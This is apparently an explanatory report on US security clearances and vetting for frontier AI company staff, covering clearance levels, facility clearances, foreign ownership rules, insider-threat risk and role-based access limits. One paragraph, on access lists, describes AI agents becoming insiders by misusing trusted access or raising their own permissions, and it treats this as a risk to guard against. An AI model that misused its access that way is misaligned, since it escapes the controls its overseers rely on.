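# Government Security Clearances for Frontier AI Company Personnel and Facilities

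## What clearances are and why AI developers might need them

In the United States, a security clearance is a government finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information at a stated level. A company needs its own finding, called a facility clearance, which applies to the company and not only to a building. The system developed around the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories and the contractors that supply them. Researchers and some lawmakers now want to extend it to frontier AI developers, or copy parts of it for them. These are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

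AI developers might need security clearances because of the sensitive information they hold. A trained model consists of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Developers also hold training methods, unreleased models and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Most engineers who could copy a frontier model go through a less thorough investigation than a clerk who will handle Top Secret cables.

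### Levels, eligibility and access

Executive Order 13526 sets three levels of classified information, based on the harm to national security that a leak could reasonably cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret (TS). *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for the US government by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that agencies keep sensitive compartmented information (SCI) inside separate control systems and compartments, and that a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to enter each one. "TS/SCI" is therefore not a fourth level, though people often speak of it as one.

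The Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, calls its clearances "access authorizations." It grants them under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which limits access to Restricted Data, a category that includes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. A Q authorization corresponds roughly to Top Secret and covers Restricted Data up to that level. An L authorization corresponds roughly to Secret but covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level. An AI company that wants to check with government scientists whether its model reveals weapon designs would therefore need staff with Q authorizations, or would have to leave that part of the test to the scientists.

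A clearance alone does not entitle its holder to read information classified at that level. Walsh and colleagues list three conditions for access: an agency has found the person eligible, the sponsoring agency has granted the clearance, and the person has a validated need to know the specific information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance for a Navy contract has no right to see intelligence reports about Chinese efforts to steal AI models, even if those reports concern her own employer.

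Three parties take part in the decision, and the split between them explains much of what AI companies find strange about it.

- The sponsor is the agency or already cleared contractor that certifies that the person needs a clearance. Nobody can apply on their own behalf.
- The investigator gathers facts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations.
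- The adjudicator decides what the facts mean, using the thirteen guidelines of a directive known as SEAD 4. The investigator has no vote.

For a young AI company, the obstacle is usually finding a sponsor. A company cannot buy a clearance, because some part of the government has to want its people to see something classified.

The government also vets people who will never see classified information. A "public trust" determination covers jobs in which poor judgment or misconduct could harm government operations or public confidence, such as running a large benefits database. Adjudicators make it under the general standards for federal employment, not SEAD 4. It applies to people who work for the government or on its behalf, so it doesn't cover an engineer who guards a private company's weights. It would otherwise seem a better fit for AI developers than a clearance, because their most valuable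 secrets are unclassified.

### Three purposes that proposals run together

"Clearances for AI labs" can mean at least three things, which the law treats very differently: letting a company do classified work for the government, letting it receive classified warnings about threats, or protecting its own unclassified secrets.

The clearance system exists for classified work, so a developer that wants to install a model on a classified network, or adapt one to classified data, needs a facility clearance and cleared staff. The National Industrial Security Program (NISP), the set of rules under which private companies hold classified information, governs how companies get both. Outsiders who test models for dangerous capabilities also need clearances. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government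 reviews before release, argued in November 2026 that private testing organizations lack the capacity and the clearances to replace such reviews.

Existing law only partly meets the need for threat warnings. If an intelligence agency learns from a source it cannot reveal that a foreign service is interested in a particular company, someone at the company needs a clearance to hear the warning. The government can grant one without buying anything from the company, because Executive Order 13549 (2010) set up a program for clearing people in private firms so that agencies can share information with them. Acting on the warning is harder. If a cleared security chief learns that a foreign service has approached an engineer, the chief is not allowed to tell the engineer's uncleared manager why the engineer should lose access, and may struggle to act at all without revealing the warning. Companies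 could get some of the information they need without clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts in industry and government, suggests that the National Security Agency's AI Security Center could share unclassified information about the methods foreign states use against laboratory staff.

Clearance law does almost nothing to protect a company's own secrets. Executive Order 13526 allows classification only of information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Weights that a company trained with its investors' money normally don't meet this test. Because the weights aren't classified, no sponsor could certify that an engineer needs access to classified information to work on them, so the engineer would have no sponsor. Restricted Data is a partial exception, because the government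 reads the Atomic Energy Act as classifying such information from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. That might cover a nuclear weapon design that a model wrote out, but a model is not Restricted Data merely because it is valuable.

A company can hold a facility clearance and employ dozens of people with Top Secret clearances without having vetted anyone for access to its model weights, because the cleared people work on a government network and the weights are stored on the company's own.

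The purposes are easily confused. Gekker and colleagues recommend adapting facility and personnel clearances for staff who handle weights, code and novel training techniques, partly because companies without clearances cannot bid for classified contracts or receive classified intelligence. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to clear the engineers who handle weights. They do distinguish a formal clearance for researchers in sensitive roles from a tailored investigation, which would borrow parts of the clearance process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance. Congress has also combined the subjects. As ClearanceJobs describes it, a provision for an "AI Security Playbook" in the Intelligence Authorization Act covers the protection of model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions in a single paragraph.

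Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* treats staff screening and security clearances separately, which makes its proposals easier to act on. He proposes that two federal agencies develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and says this may require changes to employment law. Under counterintelligence, he asks for faster clearances so that key people in industry can receive classified information. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) likewise lists threat intelligence and help with personnel vetting as separate offers to willing companies, but doesn't mention clearances.

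This distinction affects both who would be excluded from the work and how many people would need clearances. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) notes that only US citizens can obtain the clearances that government crisis work often requires. A company that takes on a classified contract can staff it with citizens. But if it required citizenship of everyone with access to its model weights, it would exclude noncitizen researchers who already work on the model, regardless of their individual records. The example developer, a hypothetical firm with 4,000 staff, might need clearances for its security chief and a few executives to receive warnings, and for one project team to work on a classified contract. To protect its weights, it would have to consider clearances for every engineer, administrator and contractor with access to them, and it may not have a list of these people.

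### The threat, and how well anyone can measure it

The case for vetting rests on insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal, sabotage or disclose what they can reach. Most proposals focus on China. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) called the country's incentives to take American AI "mixed" because Beijing has banned American models and restricted chip purchases. But he said China is still working to acquire expertise, hardware and models, and has pursued researchers with coercion and with inducements such as the Thousand Talents recruitment program. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote technology jobs in the United States.

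Two criminal cases illustrate the danger. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty.

How much a single insider could take depends on how a company arranges its systems, and public accounts of OpenAI's systems differ. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in an article that The Indian Express carried, that anyone there with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. In 2025, City AM's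 *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* had already reported a system of "information tenting," in which only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI restricted access to some projects and left the rest of its code open internally. Tenting is in effect a need-to-know rule, and OpenAI set it up without government clearances.

Nobody has published a count of attempted thefts by insiders at frontier developers, and the known cases include only those that somebody caught, so they don't show how common such attempts are. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes personnel security as an immature discipline in which many customary practices have little empirical support. It also reports that most known insiders turned against their organization after joining it, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This matters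 for clearances because a check before hiring, however deep, cannot catch someone who has not yet decided to do anything wrong. It can at most identify circumstances, such as debt or pressure on relatives abroad, that might matter later.

### What an employer's background check cannot see

Standard commercial checks typically cover criminal records and past employment, according to Gekker and colleagues. A clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, some mental health history and social media activity. Besides searching records, investigators may interview employers, neighbors, friends and relatives, according to a former executive at the CIA and the National Security Agency, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*.

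Gekker and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that sell AI security services, conclude that commercial checks "cannot identify" financial vulnerability, problematic foreign contacts or susceptibility to coercion. This overstates the difficulty of identifying financial vulnerability. Employers in many states may order a credit report, and even California, which restricts the practice, makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets. The claim is much better supported for contacts with foreign intelligence. An employer can ask an applicant about foreign business partners but has no way to learn that one of them is an intelligence officer, which the government may know. The government's continuous vetting system runs automated checks on people for as long as they have access, searching for signs of terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, among other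 categories. Private companies cannot query the government files behind those checks.

The government also has more power than private employers to make people answer. Lying on a federal vetting form can be a crime, whereas lying on a job application usually leads only to losing the job. Some agencies also require a polygraph, which the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using in hiring.

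Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to report on a candidate's character or way of life. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written authorization and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject. The act still allows the inquiry, but the disclosure that protects honest applicants against mistaken reports also warns dishonest ones. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes that the government keep the sensitive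 material and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would solve the employer's problem, but an applicant could lose a job over a file that neither she nor her employer has read.

Companies have some advantages over the government in detecting insider threats. They can see which files an engineer opens, how much data leaves a server, and whether someone requests access that their work does not require, while clearance investigators see little of this. Developers have also begun hiring counterintelligence staff. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* cites the data firm Revelio Labs, which tracks job postings and calls such hiring at frontier AI companies a new phenomenon, with most salaries between $200,000 and about $500,000. If most malicious insiders turn after they join, company monitoring may catch some whom no background investigation could have flagged.

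### The order of decisions

A company or an official who takes up the question has to settle several things, and the early answers narrow the later ones.

1. What is the vetting for, and which roles actually reach the thing that needs protection?
2. If the information is classified, who will sponsor the company for a facility clearance, and will its owners and foreign investors pass review?
3. How long will the investigation of each person take, and on what grounds might an adjudicator refuse?
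4. What happens to staff who cannot get a clearance, above all those without US citizenship, and does vetting by an allied government count for anything?
5. If there is no classified contract, under what legal authority could the government vet private employees, and do nuclear power plants or other vetted industries offer a model?
6. Once people have access, what must they and the company report, and who can take the access away?
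7. Does the vetting catch enough of the people who would do harm to justify its cost and delay?

A developer that only wants to guard its weights will not find a sponsor for a facility clearance, so after choosing the roles, it moves almost directly to the question of legal authority.

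## Deciding which roles need government vetting

Job titles are a poor guide to whom an AI developer should vet. A senior scientist may have no way to copy a model, while a junior administrator who resets passwords may be able to give herself access to every copy the company holds. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research program on tampering with AI models, repeats a Chinese news report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code. A company does better to start from what it wants to protect and work outward to the people who can reach it:

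1. List the assets: the weights of current and retired models, the training code, unpublished methods, versions of models without safety filters, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and the systems that control access to all of these.
2. For each asset, list everyone who can reach it, including contractors and anyone who could grant themselves access.
3. Estimate the worst that each of them could do alone, before a colleague had to approve it or was likely to notice.
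4. Remove the access that people don't need for their work, and require two people for the most dangerous actions.
5. Vet those who could still do serious harm, and look hardest at those who could do the most.

Limiting access comes before vetting because it also works on people whose bad intentions have gone undetected. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence about insiders into means, motive and opportunity. They put background checks under motive, and warn that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. Limiting access reduces opportunity, whatever the motive. Gekker and colleagues note that RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* also prioritized reducing the number of people with access.

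Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers count how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further on new data), and how many can access its weights. They also want a separate count of people who use versions with reduced safety filters. They recommend reporting these figures to regulators confidentially, because details of a company's defenses could help a malicious insider. Even a careful count of current permissions may be too low. Martin and Mercer observe that insiders typically acquire access beyond what their role gives them, so the company also has to check what access each account could obtain.

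### How the government grades its own positions

Federal agencies similarly assess their own jobs using the Position Designation System, which scores a position's duties by how much misconduct could damage the efficiency or integrity of government service, and how much it could damage national security. On the national security scale, a job is noncritical-sensitive if its holder could cause significant or serious damage, critical-sensitive if the damage could be exceptionally grave, and special-sensitive if it could be inestimable. The result determines how thoroughly the holder is investigated.

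An agency can designate a job as sensitive even if its holder never sees classified information, for example because the work involves protecting ports or critical infrastructure. AI developers could use the same method for staff who guard unclassified model weights, although neither these designations nor public trust determinations apply to private companies' own jobs.

The federal system also mostly takes a job's duties as given, but an AI company can redesign them, and often should. For example, an engineer who can copy the weights may only need to run experiments on them.

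A Just Security article adapts the government's approach into three tiers of vetting for AI developers' staff. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted parties. People who query unreleased models or test models for biological or cyber capabilities would answer questions about travel to certain countries and continuing personal, business or financial ties there. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a judgment adapted from SEAD 4, the directive that governs clearance decisions. The article focuses mainly on foreign staff, but if a company limited the deepest check to them, it would not examine Americans with the same access, including those in debt or under pressure.

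### The example developer

The example developer's 4,000 staff fall into four groups. All the figures are assumptions.

| What they can do | Staff | Not US citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Move weights or disable safeguards | 60 | 24 |
| Use core research systems or infrastructure | 340 | 136 |
| Query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests | 1,200 | No assumption |
| None of these | 2,400 | No assumption |

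The citizenship figures assume that 40 percent of the top 400 are not US citizens, with the same share in both groups.

Suppose the company had given every core researcher broad rights on its computing cluster, so that all 400 people in the top two groups could copy the weights. A review of permissions finds that 340 of them only need to run experiments, so the company builds a service that runs the experiments and returns results without releasing the weights. Before any background investigation begins, this reduces the number of people who need the deepest vetting from 400 to 60, and the number of noncitizens among them from 160 to 24.

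The company can cut the number of people who need vetting only so far. Keeping two authorized people in a machine room around the clock would mean filling 336 hours a week, which takes nine full-time staff before any allowance for holidays and illness. Six such rooms would need most of the group of 60.

### Role by role

Staff who can copy model weights or switch off safeguards clearly need government vetting. Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes.

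Many administrators need vetting too. A cluster administrator controls the machines that hold the weights, and an identity administrator decides which accounts can open what. Either could get to the weights even if their work doesn't require it. The company can avoid the need to vet many administrators by requiring a second person to approve new permissions and by storing the record of each change where administrators cannot erase it. Security staff who can silence alerts or edit logs pose a similar problem, since they could hide their own theft or someone else's. Analysts who only read alerts are less of a concern.

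Evaluators who test models for biological and cyber capability can do harm without copying anything. Some of them work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. The risk depends on the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that an insider gains little from misusing an internal model that is hardly more capable than public ones. But Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During those weeks, an evaluator with an unfiltered version might have been more dangerous than an engineer with the weights of a much older model. So a few people in the example developer's group of 1,200 probably need closer vetting than the rest, and who they are will change with each new model.

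Executives and directors rarely need technical access, so the company can remove it. But they can still order staff to make exceptions. If a chief executive tells an administrator to copy the weights to a new partner's server, the administrator will probably comply unless the two-person rule also applies to the chief executive. If the company seeks a facility clearance, the government will require clearances for some senior officials regardless of their technical access.

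Data-center contractors may not be among the developer's 4,000 staff, because developers often rent computing from cloud companies whose technicians handle the machines. Encryption can stop a technician who removes a drive from reading it, and an escort can watch what the technician plugs in. Cleaners don't need to be alone with the machines. For most people in these jobs, supervision and a reliable identity check will provide more security than investigating their finances. *New Paper Addresses Identity Gaps in High-Impact Support Roles* (2026), from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies' contractors and partners, makes a similar proposal for the defense industry. It recommends that DCSA, which runs most background investigations, lead a working group to identify uncleared jobs with a high potential impact and match identity checks to each job's access.

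Some accounts on the access list will belong to AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Martin and Mercer argue that an AI system, like a person, can become an insider by misusing access that an organization has trusted it with. Nobody can investigate an agent's past, so the company has to rely on limiting what the agent can access. Delaney and colleagues suggest that developers report whether their models can run commands, change production code without human review, or raise their own permissions.

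### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report, led by Nevo, described 38 ways of attacking an AI developer and set five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker the developer could probably withstand. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 adds professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 adds routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 adds those states' top-priority operations.

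An insider acting for personal reasons therefore falls under level 3. An insider recruited and directed by a foreign intelligence service falls under levels 4 and 5, and government files are most useful against this kind of insider. Some developers have publicly committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In a February 2026 risk report quoted by Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that its ASL-3 safeguards still did not cover "sophisticated insiders".

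Gekker and colleagues think private investment could bring developers to level 3 in about a year and to level 4 in two or three. They estimate that level 5 would take at least five years, with support from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, which is writing a standard for level 5, is more hopeful. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), said in the talk *Security* that its mission was to make level 5 possible for American developers within three years. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of level 5.

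### The five sensitivity levels

The task force published the first version of its standard in 2026. It requires a company to give every position one of five sensitivity levels, or SenLs, and to review that level every year and whenever the position's duties or access change significantly. A SenL grades a single job, unlike RAND's levels, which grade a company's defenses.

| Level | Positions | Vetting | Monitoring | Duties in the access agreement |
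|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Baseline corporate access | Disclosure form, with rescreening every 18 months | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Left to a separate document | Disclosure form | More intensive | Adds reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
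| SenL-4 | Left to a separate document | Adds interviews with the employee and references | More intensive again | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of weights, in separate compartments | As for SenL-4, with rescreening every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of all work on compartmented systems | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after they leave |

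Two people must authorize any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must be a SenL-5 custodian. Two authorized people must also be present at all times in the shielded areas that hold the protected network. Only SenL-5 staff may enter those areas unescorted. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and vendors, must stay with a SenL-5 escort, and the company logs what they do.

The separate document contains much of what a company would need to apply the scheme. It defines the levels in detail and sets out how to vet people, judge the results and handle provisional access, as well as what should trigger closer monitoring. With only the standard, a company could recognize a SenL-5 custodian but couldn't tell whether a given researcher belonged at SenL-2, 3 or 4. The standard's references date the document to November 2025 and give a web address. In a January 2026 post on Hacker News,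 luiscosio, who helped to develop the framework, described the document as one of those the project had published. He or she also explained that a company first labels its assets by sensitivity and then ties each label to rules on access, as in the procedure above.

The standard requires every employee to fill in a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire that the government uses for clearances, whereas Just Security would give most staff only status and list checks. The example developer would have to collect forms even from the 2,400 people who have no access to anything sensitive. If it rescreened everyone at the slowest permitted rate, it would still process almost 2,700 people a year.

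The escort rule could also enlarge the top group. Any system with a network path to protected information must be inside a shielded area. Read literally, this requirement covers the terminals researchers use to work with a protected model. If the example developer protected all its unreleased models this way, its 60 custodians would have to escort 1,540 colleagues, or about 26 each. The company would then have to either protect only its most dangerous models to this standard or move many researchers up to SenL-5, which would reverse much of the reduction in access.

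The task force accepts that private vetting has inherent limits, and names classified contracts, information sharing and new legislation as ways to involve the government. Government help would add most for the 60 people a foreign service has the strongest reason to recruit. For the 340, the company could rely on interviews and reports of foreign contacts. It could monitor the 1,200 mainly through their use of the models, and give the other 2,400 an ordinary hiring check.

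### Secrets that fit in a researcher's head

This plan assumes that the most valuable secrets are files. No one could memorize a frontier model's weights, but a researcher may be able to remember a training method. Someone who knows which of ten approaches worked, and why the other nine failed, can explain it without touching a company computer. Most of the example developer's 340 core staff and some of the 1,200 would know something like this. If methods are worth as much as weights, deep vetting of 60 people misses most of those who could give away the company's lead. Covering the top two groups would mean vetting almost seven times as many people, and adding the third would bring that to almost 27 times.

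The public record gives this objection some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025, whereas the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 did steal trade secrets. But he took thousands of pages, including hardware designs and software for training models. He would have had less reason to copy so much if he could have remembered what he needed. The record also underrepresents secrets shared in conversation, which, unlike copying, usually leaves no trace.

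Weights still deserve separate protection, because someone who learns only a method needs chips, data and skilled staff to build a working model. An insider also needs access to the company's systems, not just knowledge of its methods, to sabotage a training run or disable safeguards.

Vetting more people would do little to stop methods from spreading when researchers change jobs, which is the most common way they spread. Investigators have no reason to hold a possible future move to a competitor against an honest engineer, and California, where many developers are based, voids most noncompete agreements. The task force's restrictions on former staff apply at SenL-5, so they would probably not cover a researcher who knows a valuable method but never had custody of the weights.

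Other controls deal more directly with what researchers know. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how states could enforce limits on AI research, suggests having researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, running monitoring software on their computers, and reviewing results before publication. These measures make it harder to record or publish a secret, but researchers will still remember it. A company can also tell fewer people, though this hampers research, which depends on colleagues comparing results. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow the work and put off talented recruits.

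Secrets can also leak through a model's answers. Replying to luiscosio, another Hacker News user argued that locking up weights is futile because anyone who can query a model has indirect access to what it has learned. The reply was that the project is testing connections too narrow to carry much data. For the 1,200 staff who query unreleased models, limiting output volume and logging use address this leak more directly than investigating each person's past.

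The objection does show that a company should choose whom to vet by what people know as well as which files they can access, at least for its few most valuable methods. If the example developer limited knowledge of its best new training method to a project team of 40 from the group of 340, it could vet them alongside the 60 who control the weights and safeguards. Deep vetting would then cover 100 people instead of all 400 in the top two groups.

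## Obtaining a facility clearance

The example developer can decide on its own to look more closely at its 100 most sensitive staff, but under the federal rule for cleared contractors, it "cannot apply for its own entity eligibility determination," the rule's term for a facility clearance (eCFR, *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*). Either the agency buying the classified work or a contractor that already holds a clearance must ask DCSA to consider the company.

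A company cannot sponsor itself because the government grants clearances to meet its own needs. The rule's first condition is therefore that the company needs classified information for a legitimate government purpose. DCSA also pays for the processing, according to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job site for cleared workers. If companies could apply freely, many would probably do so for the prestige. The rule also discourages this by barring cleared companies from using their clearance in advertising.

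Wanting to guard model weights does not qualify a company for a facility clearance, however valuable the weights are. A government contract does not always qualify it either. DCSA drops cases in which a contractor's staff need background checks to use a government computer system or enter a base but will not see anything classified. A developer that sells an agency an unclassified chatbot could easily be in that position.

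### Getting in for the first time

A sponsor usually proves the need with a DD Form 254, where the agency states what classified information the contractor will handle and how to protect it. The rule lets a sponsor act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to compete. Companies say this rarely happens. *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025), by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, found that agencies seldom release the form before awarding the contract. One company said of facility clearances (FCLs), "Can't bid without FCL; can't get FCL without award."

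MITRE's interviewees blamed inexperience more than policy. Contracting officers change jobs often, and some have never sponsored anyone. One contractor wrote the form for its agency and still went through four to six drafts over weeks or months. Companies can instead seek sponsorship from an established contractor, which some find faster, but that contractor takes a share of the profit and may see the newcomer's proprietary information. The established contractor also has good reason to choose a partner that already has a clearance.

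Jones points out that a subcontractor can bid without a clearance if the bid itself requires no classified material, and that a main contractor that wants an uncleared partner for classified work must ask the government to start the clearance process. The law is therefore less strict than the companies' complaint suggests, and Gekker and colleagues' warning that uncleared companies cannot bid for classified contracts is too broad.

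Leading AI developers are also better placed than most newcomers because agencies want their models and so have a reason to sponsor the companies. The problem is probably worse for small organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Like the small firms in MITRE's study, they have few cleared staff and no product that an agency urgently wants.

Some approvals avoid the full process, but each has a narrow use:

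- The Pentagon's Enhanced Security Program clears experts at companies without a facility clearance so that officials can discuss classified matters with them. It stops at Secret. None of the companies MITRE interviewed had heard of it, and they thought it would be of little use below Top Secret.
- An agency can request a limited clearance for a company to perform one narrowly defined contract. The agency must explain why the need is compelling and formally accept the risk.
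- The Department of Homeland Security can approve a company to receive classified information about threats to critical infrastructure. This approval is not equivalent to a facility clearance, so a company that later wins a classified defense contract would still need one.

### From the sponsor's request to the decision

Once a sponsor has come forward, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. The sponsor sends DCSA its justification, normally with the DD Form 254 and a description of the work.
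2. If DCSA accepts the request, it sends the company a welcome email. The company then has 20 days, including weekends, to submit its governance documents, ownership charts and forms.
3. On one of those forms, the SF 328, the company discloses its foreign interests, including owners, directors, contracts and sources of income.
4. The company lists its key management personnel, the people with the power to influence how it is run or how it performs classified work. An investor with a veto on the board can qualify.
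5. DCSA decides which of them need clearances. The company formally excludes the others through a board resolution, in wording that the rule prescribes.
6. By day 45 the company submits investigation requests and fingerprints for the managers who need clearances.
7. DCSA weighs the foreign interests, settles any protective measures with the company, and grants or refuses the clearance. It may grant an interim clearance first, at its sole discretion.

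The company's senior management official, who has ultimate authority over its operations, must hold a clearance, and so must its facility security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program. The company cannot exclude any of them from this requirement. The last two must be US citizens and employees, though one person may do both jobs. Another section of the rule on eCFR requires the people in all three posts to hold clearances at the same level as the company's own. A developer that wants a Top Secret facility clearance would therefore usually need a chief executive who can get a Top Secret clearance.

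This requirement could help with the separate problem of threat warnings. Under the rule, the senior management official is expected to base decisions on classified threat reports. A chief executive who had taken no interest in counterintelligence would have to learn what the government knew about threats to the company's classified work, and might also hear about threats to its other secrets.

A developer that wants to keep its top management out of the clearance process can set up a subsidiary for government work. DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately. If the subsidiary will do all the classified work, the government may exclude the parent from classified information instead of clearing it, according to the copy of a related regulation on CustomsMobile. Google, for example, set up Google Public Sector in 2022. The disadvantage is that most of the people who built the model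 would remain in the uncleared parent.

### How long it takes, and why packages come back

DCSA does not publish an average processing time and tells applicants that it cannot give one. MITRE's figures are the best available substitute. The companies MITRE studied reported that DCSA took an average of 40 weeks to approve a foreign-interests form, and three interviewees said approval took about two years. For a newcomer with significant foreign ownership, the whole process could take up to three years.

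These are companies' own reports, and companies have an interest in a lighter process. MITRE's headline sample size of 6,734 companies is also misleading. MITRE heard from 105 organizations and reached the larger number by counting every company that the participating consortiums and security firms represented.

DCSA's figures suggest that many cases take less than 40 weeks. Jones cites budget documents showing that DCSA issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. At that rate, about 870 cases would be open at any time if each took 40 weeks. The gap may exist because DCSA doesn't count packages it has sent back to companies, or because the companies in MITRE's study had unusually complicated ownership. Jones warns against estimating waiting times from the size of the queue, and this gap supports the warning.

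DCSA returns most packages at least once. Holland & Knight (2023), a law firm, reported that DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsors' requests and 70 percent of companies' packages for new or upgraded clearances. DCSA's *Updated sponsorship and facility clearance package submission procedures* (2023) announced stricter rules to reduce the rework. Since then, according to Jones, sponsors that resubmit a request with the same defects have lost their place in the queue, and DCSA has discontinued the packages of companies that do the same. In December 2025 DCSA said it was returning 67 percent of the 1,500 to 1,700 packages it handled each year. That figure is not directly comparable with those from 2023 because it combines types of package that DCSA had previously counted separately.

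DCSA usually returns a package because it is incomplete, and a return is not a finding that the company is untrustworthy. Sponsors fail to show a real need for classified access or send a DD Form 254 that contradicts their request. Companies submit management charts instead of ownership charts, give vague answers about foreign contracts, or list key managers who don't match their governance documents. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions had errors or gaps. Companies did not dispute this, but complained that DCSA pointed out the errors a few at a time, so each correction led to another round.

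Companies told MITRE that the current SF 328 takes an average of 138 hours of work, more than one person working full time could do before the 20-day deadline. Gathering the information can take many months because it involves lawyers, investors and foreign affiliates. A company that waits for the welcome email to start will probably miss the deadline or submit a poorly prepared form.

If the example developer spent three months preparing its form before an agency sponsored it, and the review then took MITRE's average of 40 weeks, it would get its clearance about a year after it began. The engineers for the contract can be investigated during the company's review. Top Secret cases average 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, so the engineers would on average be ready about five weeks before the company, but they could not see anything classified until DCSA cleared the company.

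A government shutdown can lengthen the wait. On October 31, 2025, a month after federal funding lapsed, DCSA's *Voice of Industry* (2025) announced that the agency would begin processing facility clearances for companies supporting work exempt from the shutdown.

### Foreign investors, offices and directors

DCSA looks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) because a foreign investor might use its position to obtain classified information or disrupt classified work. A company with a foreign investor can still qualify, because DCSA and the company can agree on measures that limit what the investor can do. These measures become stricter as the investor's rights increase.

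| Measure | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The investor cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | Record the foreign stake and bar the investor from classified information |
| Security control agreement | The investor has a right to a board seat but does not effectively control the company | Add at least one outside director whom the government approves |
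| Special security agreement | The investor effectively owns or controls the company | Give approved outside directors a majority over the owner's representatives |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The investor effectively owns or controls the company but gives up its votes | Hand those votes to at least three cleared US citizens |

The stricter measures also require the company to control its contacts with the foreign owner, for example by monitoring visits, email and shared services. A proxy agreement or voting trust disrupts the owner most but leaves the company free to compete for any classified work. Under a special security agreement, the company may need a further finding that its access serves the national interest before it can see Top Secret or other especially sensitive information. In 2018 ISOO, the office that oversees the industrial security program, explained that some companies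 must wait longer because the agencies that control nuclear data, communications security and compartmented intelligence have to agree.

Leading American AI developers have foreign investors, most of which hold minority stakes. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, with more than 10 percent according to press accounts. Anthropic named GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, as a lead investor in its February 2026 funding round, and MGX of Abu Dhabi also took part. Which measure would apply depends on an investor's say over the board as well as the size of its stake. If a Japanese fund held 12 percent of the example developer's votes and had no say over its board, a board resolution might be enough. If the fund could name one of nine directors, DCSA would probably require a security control agreement, even with the same stake.

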